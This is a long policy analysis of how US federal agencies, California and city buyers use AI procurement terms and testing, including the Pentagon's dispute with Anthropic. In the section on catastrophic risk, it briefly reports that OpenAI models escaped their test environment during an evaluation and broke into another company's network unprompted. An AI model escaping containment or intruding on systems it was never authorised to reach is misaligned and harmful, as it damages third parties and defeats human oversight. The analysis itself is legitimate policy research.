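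Under the memo, a contract must bar the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency agrees. The agency must also be able to check the system's performance and risks regularly. When it runs an independent evaluation, it must use test data that resemble what the system will handle and that the supplier can't see. Hiding the data makes it harder for the supplier to tune its product to the test. The agency may instead let the supplier do the testing if officials watch closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough to reproduce.

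The strictest terms apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, a person's rights, safety or access to public services. According to the National Law Review, a companion memo requires agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and to stop using high-impact systems that fall short. These terms cover harm from the agency's own use of the system. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, sold its disability-claims system to a benefits agency, it would have to help the agency assess the risk of wrongful denials, but it would not have to show whether the same model could help a stranger plan a cyberattack.

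The second memo carries out a July 2025 order from President Trump on "woke AI". It covers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral unless a user asks for a particular slant. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, told agencies to request four things from every LLM supplier:

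- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the results of bias tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, so a developer that altered its model to meet a European or state safety law might have to disclose the change to its federal customer.

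Large developers commonly publish most of these documents anyway, so requiring them adds little cost and gives the government little leverage. The memo directs agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, which would help them terminate a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a problem. But Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only where practicable, before extending them at the latest. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

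### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, turned the memo into a clause. The officers must put the clause in new contracts for information technology and several kinds of professional services that involve AI.

The clause requires more than Vought's memo did. The memo's neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments. Under the clause, the contractor promises that the system will not by default "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint, whatever its developer intended. People disagree about which answers are neutral, so even a contractor that has acted in good faith can't be certain it has complied.

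Contractors test their own systems, using test suites that the government approves. One method is to give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in their political slant and compare the answers. Contractors must recheck compliance every year and provide a summary if the department asks. They must give advance notice of changes to the model, its training data or its safety policies that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its outputs. They must also describe, on request, the red teaming they did before deployment.

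If the department finds a material failure, it can notify the contractor and set a deadline for fixing the problem at the contractor's expense. A contractor that misses the deadline may lose payment for the affected work, have parts of the system suspended or lose the contract. The department can also record the failure in its evaluation of the contractor's past performance, which may damage later bids. Tillipman pointed out that making compliance material also means a contractor that falsely certifies it can face liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

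Contractors must pass the clause to subcontractors at every tier, so a developer that supplies a model to a larger contractor may have to accept terms it never negotiated with the government. But the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. The clause therefore leaves out much of the department's most advanced AI work. The department said applying the policy to research was too complex for now and promised further guidance.

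Outside the clause, the letter requires an assessment of each planned system's impact, and the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing to any high-impact purchase. Before use, systems must pass validation tests for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness. They must also follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, which is otherwise voluntary. These requirements cover more than political neutrality, but the officials running each purchase choose the risks and test thresholds.

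### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government can buy through, so its AI clause reaches further than the Energy Department's. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA meant the clause for its Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved suppliers, and for other government-wide contracts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. GSA released it on 6 March and a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

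In late September GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory on 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when an agency buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and the LLM receives or produces government data. This can include chatbots, AI agents and AI writing tools, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally.

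The clause protects the government's inputs, the model's outputs, and "government usage context", meaning records that result from an agency's use of the model and reveal how the agency works. Cloud hosts and maintenance firms may access government data only as needed to perform the contract. Where the clause conflicts with a supplier's own policies or terms of service, the clause prevails.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quoted the terms that govern a model's behaviour. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could test for dangerous capabilities under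 these terms, but it is not required to run any tests.

A contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers worse. The seven-day rule comes closest to a safety duty, but it covers only changes for the worse, so a supplier whose guardrails were weak from the start would not have to report that.

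The contractor must make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must show compliance through its subcontracts, attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

### Who objected, and what changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Much of the industry criticism was about holding suppliers responsible for models they don't control. Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for those models, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and asked it to withdraw the draft.

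Nvidia argued that the draft would shut open models out of federal contracts because their publishers couldn't accept the duties it would have placed on them. Those publishers may never see government data or have any contact with the government. The final clause follows Nvidia's suggestion to base obligations on who handles the data, and binds subcontractors only if they handle government data.

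GSA also exempted "fully open" models from the clause's requirements on foreign control. These are models whose code and training data are published along with their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Models with only their weights published were not exempted. Palantir got less of what it sought, because the prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause.

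The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, said that contractors who merely operate a model can't guarantee its neutrality. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence for the government and its protection of contractors' intellectual property, but asked for a phased start. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the June draft also added written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts if the terms remained too burdensome. Suppliers can avoid GSA's clause this way without giving up federal work, which limits the agency's leverage.

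Civil liberties groups worried that officials could use the neutrality rules to punish companies for political reasons. GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments, and Tillipman responded, "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the principles if the government asks. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left officials some room to pressure a vendor, though much less than the drafts had.

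### Checks, penalties and catastrophic risk

| Rule | Who wrote the standard | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General OMB memo | OMB | The agency, or the supplier under its watch | Depends on the contract |
| OMB neutrality memo | The White House and OMB | The agency, from the supplier's documents | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct the problem |
| Energy Department clause | The department, building on OMB's principles | The contractor tests and the department reviews | Lost payment, a poor performance record or termination |
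| GSA clause | GSA | The government, through tests and the supplier's records | Suspension, termination and capped decommissioning costs |

None of the four rules requires a supplier to hire a private assessor to judge its model. The main exception in the surrounding rules is cloud security. The Energy Department's letter refers to FedRAMP, the federal authorisation programme for cloud services, which uses private assessors. No private committee wrote any of these standards either, although OMB generally prefers private consensus standards. Industry influenced GSA's text through public comments, which outsiders can read and compare with the result.

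The rules cover little of the dangerous behaviour that frontier models can show. The reporting duties above concern problems with the product an agency is using, such as biased outputs or weaker guardrails, and don't cover accidents inside a developer's own laboratory. Five US senators described one such accident in a letter published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so.

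The penalties are also too small to support an expensive safety standard. Suppose Larkfield expects $8 million in profit from a $40 million order under the GSA clause. If the government ended the order for cause, Larkfield would lose that profit and owe at most $10 million for decommissioning. If compliance costs $500,000, Larkfield does better by complying than by cheating as long as the chance of detection and punishment is above 2.8%. If the clause instead required a $50 million safety programme, Larkfield would turn down the order however well the government checked, because the programme would cost far more than the order earned. Other damages or the loss of other federal work would raise the cost of cheating, but the programme could be worth paying for only if more of Larkfield's business depended on it.

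### The June 2026 order on frontier models

The federal government has a process for testing the most capable models, separate from these contract terms. Trump established it on 2 June 2026 in an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told officials to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold after consulting other officials.

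Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed during development. If it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before the model is widely available. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in industry wanted 14.

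The "covered" designation means that a model is capable enough to need special handling, not that it has passed a safety test. The order sets no level of protection that the model's developer must reach. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not help with biological weapons or loss of control. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

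The Commerce Department's CAISI and its predecessor have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nonetheless called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. According to Tillipman, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. CAISI had also agreed in March to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform on which agencies try out AI systems. This agreement links CAISI to federal buying but does not make a CAISI test a requirement for selling to the government.

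The June order gave the decisive role to the NSA instead. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the order took effect. Tillipman would have kept the public standard at CAISI, with the NSA contributing threat information in a confidential annex and accredited private assessors doing some of the testing. Bidders could then read the standard without seeing the test questions.

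### From voluntary review to a condition of sale

Tillipman argued that the voluntary review could become mandatory for suppliers through any of the three routes by which requirements enter federal contracts: an act of Congress, a presidential order that OMB and the agencies turn into contract terms, or a single agency's solicitation.

Congress has not taken the first route, and the audit provisions in the Great American AI Act draft do not involve federal contracts.

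Agencies have used the second route to require political neutrality. Trump signed the order on "woke AI" in July 2025, OMB issued its memo that December, and the Energy Department had a clause by May 2026, about nine and a half months after the order. GSA's clause took 15 months. At the Energy Department's pace, a clause based on the June 2026 order would appear in March 2027, so it means little that none had appeared by early December 2026.

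More importantly, the 2025 order told OMB to write purchasing guidance, while the 2026 order did not. GSA completed its clause nearly four months after the June order, yet Will and Wiley's lawyers do not list participation in the frontier review among the clause's duties. The government-wide purchasing regulation has been slow to cover AI at all. In late October it still had no rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

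Tillipman's better evidence comes from national security. A presidential memorandum issued within days of the June order tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose pattern of conduct conflicts with its AI policies. It also covers subcontractors. Developers had already seen the government try to exclude Anthropic in a contract dispute, so they had reason to take the threat seriously.

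The third route is much harder to check because an agency can add a scoring factor to one solicitation without announcing a policy, and a contractor's demands on its suppliers are usually private. Tillipman's argument that an agency would want a central assessment is plausible, since few purchasing officials can test a frontier model themselves. But her case rests on how earlier security programmes developed and on suppliers' incentives, and she does not identify a solicitation that rewards participation in the review.

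OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August and accepted the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The hope of federal business may have influenced them, but Tillipman noted that by cooperating they could also help shape the terms and strengthen the case against a compulsory scheme.

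They had also just seen the government use a much stronger power. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. According to the five senators, Anthropic couldn't reliably identify those users in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI had meanwhile limited access to its newest model after talks with the administration. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the cooperation in August came from the prospect of contracts.

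Secrecy makes the framework a poor basis for a contract condition. The White House told companies at the August meeting that it would not publish the text, and *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework itself. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concerns that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. A bidder could challenge a requirement in a solicitation, but Tillipman doubted that the challenge could extend to the classified benchmark behind the requirement.

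On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards, structure and operating details made public. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could favour those companies' models and encourage regulatory capture. The concern would be more serious if agencies made participation a condition of sale, because smaller developers would then be competing for contracts under rules that only their largest rivals had seen.

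### Grants

No federal research or computing grant appears to depend on a developer's AI safety practices. The June order told OMB to look for existing grant money for applicants developing AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. This would pay for useful security work, but the order did not require recipients to meet a safety standard in the rest of their business. The National Institutes of Health does require this of its grant recipients through its biosafety rules.

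The administration has instead used grants to discourage state regulation of AI. A December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding, as far as federal law allows, from states with AI laws the department considered onerous. The restriction applied to what remained of a $42 billion programme after states had paid to build networks. The order also told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants. According to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, the stated reason was that different rules in every state make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. A state that required developers to test their models for catastrophic risks could therefore lose federal money if the department judged its law too burdensome.

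## California's vendor order and city buyers' AI factsheets

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted state purchasing (*California to bar AI vendors that can’t prove bias safeguards*, 2026), so states can still choose the terms on which they buy AI. Governor Gavin Newsom used this freedom on 30 March 2026 in *Executive Order N-5-26* (State of California, 2026). Some cities were already asking AI vendors to fill in a standard questionnaire, and their experience gives some idea of the likely results of California's approach.

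### Newsom's order

Newsom gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A vendor would "attest to and explain" its policies for protecting public safety and preventing misuse of its technology. The order lists harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance and detention. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, though the departments could add other harms.

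This is self-attestation, because nobody outside the vendor has to check the statement. The order also sets no penalty for a false one. Newsom asked only for recommendations, on certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting, but some coverage made the order sound much stricter. *California to bar AI vendors that can't prove bias safeguards* reported that vendors would have to prove they had safeguards or risk losing access to contracts, and a Bloomberg Government commentary, *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, credited Newsom with giving AI guardrails "teeth". The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest" in *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026). Another firm, Akin Gump, wrote in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the order lacks the force of law and leaves existing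 contracts alone.

One part of the order does rely on an outside judgment. Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency how the state could avoid contracting with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A court ruling is much better evidence than a vendor's own statement, but it comes after the harm and only if someone sues.

The order also makes California less dependent on federal decisions about suppliers. When a federal agency newly designates a company a supply-chain risk, as the Pentagon had just done to Anthropic, the state's chief information security officer must review the designation. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from the company. A developer that loses federal business in a dispute over contract terms could therefore keep its California sales,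 which slightly weakens the federal government's leverage.

### What California had issued by December 2026

The recommendations were due on 28 July. Newsom had asked the departments to submit them to him rather than publish them, and no public text was evident by early December. A month after the deadline, the state's guidance for buyers, *GenAI disclosure and contract language*, still described only the older disclosure rules.

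Under those rules, a bidder must tell the state in writing if it plans to supply generative AI, or to use it in a way that materially affects a state system, the contract or the risk to the state. The state may disqualify a bidder that does not disclose this. Before 2025, bidders also completed a factsheet about the AI system, but the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) abolished the form. The buying agency's chief information officer now assesses the risk after a bidder gives notice. According to *Chapter 2300* (2025) of the state's contracting manual, special contract terms apply if that assessment and a consultation with the Department of Technology indicate moderate or high risk.

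NationGraph, a data company, did report that the departments had set certification standards, but it named no document containing them. In *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026), it counted nine AI solicitations in the 30 days to 27 August, up from an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year, and attributed the increase to the new standards. However, the buyers it listed were local bodies, such as the San Diego police and a housing authority, while Newsom's order directs state agencies. NationGraph had also counted 17 solicitations in July 2025, long before the order.

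In September Newsom signed SB 813, California's bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria IVOs must meet. In November the governor's office announced, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a recommendation that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing from training through deployment. These requirements would apply even to companies that sold nothing to the state.

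### Whether the state's purchasing can set a national benchmark

Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted in *California to bar AI vendors that can’t prove bias safeguards*, thought California wanted to set "a benchmark for de facto AI standards". NationGraph expected vendors to carry the state's standards into other markets. Supporters of this view often note that 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies are based in California, a figure from the governor's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). But where companies are based mainly affects the state's power to regulate them and hardly affects its power as a customer.

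A better figure is the $12.21 billion in contracts that California awarded in fiscal year 2024–25, according to the California Department of General Services' *Pulse* (2026). That total covers purchases of every kind, with no separate figure for AI, and is well below what the federal government spent on information technology and related engineering alone in 2019. If 5% of it went to AI and vendors kept a fifth of that as profit, they would make about $122 million, or $12 million each if ten vendors shared it equally. Each vendor's share would easily pay for a careful policy statement, but not for a $50 million safety programme.

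California's statewide deal with Anthropic shows some bargaining power. It lets state departments buy the AI assistant Claude at a 50% discount and offers cities and counties the same price and free training. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) said the state was using its purchasing power to get tools quickly and at the best price, and mentioned no safety attestation. A discount also reduces the developer's profit from the contract, so the developer has less reason to pay for anything else the state might require.

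Attestations could still spread across the country, since vendors that have written one for California can send it to other buyers with almost no extra work. The effect would be weaker than that of Section 508, the federal accessibility rule, which led vendors to change the product they sold to everyone. California could probably set a benchmark for what AI vendors write about themselves, but there is much less reason to think its purchases could change how frontier developers train and test their models.

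### The GovAI Coalition's factsheet

The GovAI Coalition began in 2023 as a group of US state and local governments looking for practical ways to manage AI, and now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet asks vendors 23 open-ended questions about topics such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and independent evaluations. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed sheets. Vendors generally must submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members, but reviewers mainly check sheets for completeness rather than accuracy.

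In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 factsheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, all for systems sold to US local governments. Two researchers scored each factsheet separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then resolved their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and attended coalition meetings. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at companies with 50 or fewer employees, so the interviews are better evidence about small firms that build applications than about frontier developers.

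The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 sheets got the top score for describing the system's uses and limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images". Another ten identified the type of data, such as old permit files from city departments, but rarely its source or whom it represented.

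Answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one sheets gave no results, and 18 of those named or alluded to a measure without giving a number. Vendors that gave a score usually described the test data only as internal or proprietary, as in a claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, which a buyer could have used to compare products. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report. That figure may be useful to a city, but it does not measure whether the reports were correct.

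The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the information was accurate. A vendor whose factsheet has little detail may have tested its product thoroughly and kept the results private. Several interviewees explained why vendors left information out. Some vendors expected anything they sent to a government to become public under freedom-of-information laws, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data the developer had used. Palantir raised a similar difficulty about GSA's federal clause, and requiring an attestation cannot solve it if the vendor lacks the information.

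### How buyers used the answers

Some officials wanted to use the factsheets to judge whether a product was good and safe enough for their city. Most factsheets were too vague for that, and some agencies lacked the expertise to interpret more technical answers. Agencies often relied instead on security and management certifications, such as SOC 2 and ISO. These give some assurance about how a company runs its business, but not about whether its model is accurate or biased.

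Other officials cared less about technical details. One from a small city wanted to know only how a product would solve the city's problem, which suited vendors that used the public registry to advertise. The factsheets seemed most useful for starting conversations. When a vendor wrote that it controlled bias through mandatory human review, an official could ask who did the reviews and what they looked for. One agency employee said a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it.

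That kind of trust can produce better information, but it is a poor basis for deciding who is eligible for a contract. If an honest admission can lose a vendor the sale, the vendor has good reason to leave it off the factsheet. Vague answers are also safe for the vendor. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, tells a city that its system has "high accuracy". The city can't test the system, and even if it could, no result would prove the claim false. In the model of a supplier's choice, the chance of punishment is then close to zero, so raising the penalty has almost no effect.

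Newsom's order is open to the same problem, since companies asked to "explain their policies and safeguards" can decide how much to reveal. California has more staff than a small city and could question vendors closely, but it would need to ask for claims specific enough to check. Kuehnert and colleagues did not measure whether any vendor had lost a contract because of a poor factsheet, or whether products with fuller factsheets worked better. They therefore provide strong evidence about what vendors write, but much weaker evidence about how it affects what cities buy.

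### Proposed remedies

In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), FAS proposed making factsheets a condition of winning or renewing a state contract. It found few provisions of this kind in existing AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, where 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. A mandate would deal with vendors that refuse to answer, but it could easily produce more of the vague answers that the coalition already receives. Narrower questions would help more. If buyers asked for the test data, the measure and the score, they could see at once what was missing, and a false number could justify a penalty. Kuehnert and colleagues left open whether compulsion makes vendors more forthcoming or more guarded.

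FAS also recommended tiers of review according to risk, modelled on practice in San José and Colorado. A city could then put most of its effort into systems that affect benefits or policing, and very little into a tool that summarises meetings. But somebody has to put each system in the right tier. California officials reported under a state law that they did not use automated systems for important decisions about people's lives. A year later they admitted that they did, CalMatters reported in *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). A government that doesn't identify its own high-risk systems will also fail to ask their vendors the harder questions.

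A badge could distinguish vendors that disclose more, giving them some commercial return for revealing information that might help their competitors. But a vendor could earn the badge by frankly describing a bad product, and a busy official might take the badge as a sign of quality. Kuehnert and colleagues advised the coalition not to base its quality certification on factsheets alone. They suggested combining documents with independent audits, trial deployments and reports from other governments that had bought the same product, though they had not tested whether this combination works.

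Pilots give a city its own evidence but take considerable staff time. Emily Royall led a team at the City of San Antonio that ran nearly 30 pilots in seven years. Royall wrote in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025) that image-recognition and other classification systems trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets. When the team turned its lessons into requirements for larger purchases, it found that one city lacked the market power to make them work.

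Royall proposed that cities agree on performance benchmarks and buy together. In cooperative purchasing, one government runs a competition and others buy through the resulting contract, so a vendor that meets the benchmark gains access to many customers. The vendor could also spread the cost of tests across several sales. A $200,000 evaluation is too expensive for a vendor that expects $100,000 in profit from one city, but three such sales would more than cover it. Frontier safety costs much more. Even if all 600 coalition members spent $1 million each through the same contract, and one vendor won all of that business at a 10% profit margin, its $60 million profit would barely cover a $50 million safety programme.

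Royall acknowledged that the independent laboratories and certification processes that support other public purchases do not yet exist for AI, and that many municipal uses have no benchmarks. San Antonio's pilots suggest that a product that passes a shared test in one city may still fail in another, so cities would need to keep some local testing even if they shared most of the cost. FAS warned that cooperative contracts can lock many governments into the same terms. Some of the AI contracts it studied run for a decade or more, so a badly drafted safety clause could remain in force in dozens of cities long after the product had changed.

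## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

City buyers have too little money to change how developers build their models. The Pentagon has much more, and in early 2026 it used its position as a customer to try to get safety limits removed. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and the government excluded the company from defence work. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal.

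### From contract to ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won awards with the same ceiling that year.

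Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for commercial customers. Military users could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and strikes it without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

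In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

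NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the government that if a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure how they will be able to use it. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief on the government's side. Amodei accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

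Anthropic had the stronger claim on reliability, since a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails. It objected to surveillance partly on the grounds that the law was out of date, and updating the law is a matter for Congress. But a company doesn't normally need to win such an argument to decline a sale.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

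Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The Yale Journal on Regulation observed that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but invoked a rarely used statute.

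### The California ruling

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

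Lin found the motive in what officials wrote at the time. In his announcement, Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". According to the memo supporting the designation, the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern in the two years the two limits had been in force.

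The government answered that it would have designated Anthropic for refusing the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Lin thought the government's other arguments undermined this one. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the risk.

Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as a buyer. They weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that this lenient test covers decisions such as ending a contract, but not a public campaign to cut a company off from other private businesses. She added that the government would have lost under the lenient test too, because such a broad ban had little relation to the risk the government described.

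The case also exposed problems with how the Pentagon assessed that risk. Its regulations call for an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Amodei. His four-page memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

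Lin also found that Anthropic had received no proper notice or chance to respond before the ban, and that it did not fit the definition in the 2010 law at issue. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. It did not allow Hegseth to order defence contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The appeals ruling

The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

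Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. His reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, rests on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had argued for AI safety since its founding, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and excluded the company only after he rejected the contract term. Katsas therefore treated the dispute as contractual and gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post.

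The wording of the 2018 law also made the government's case easier. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use, and does not mention an adversary. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so neither word, on this reading, requires a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, called the decision a troubling precedent for defence contractors.

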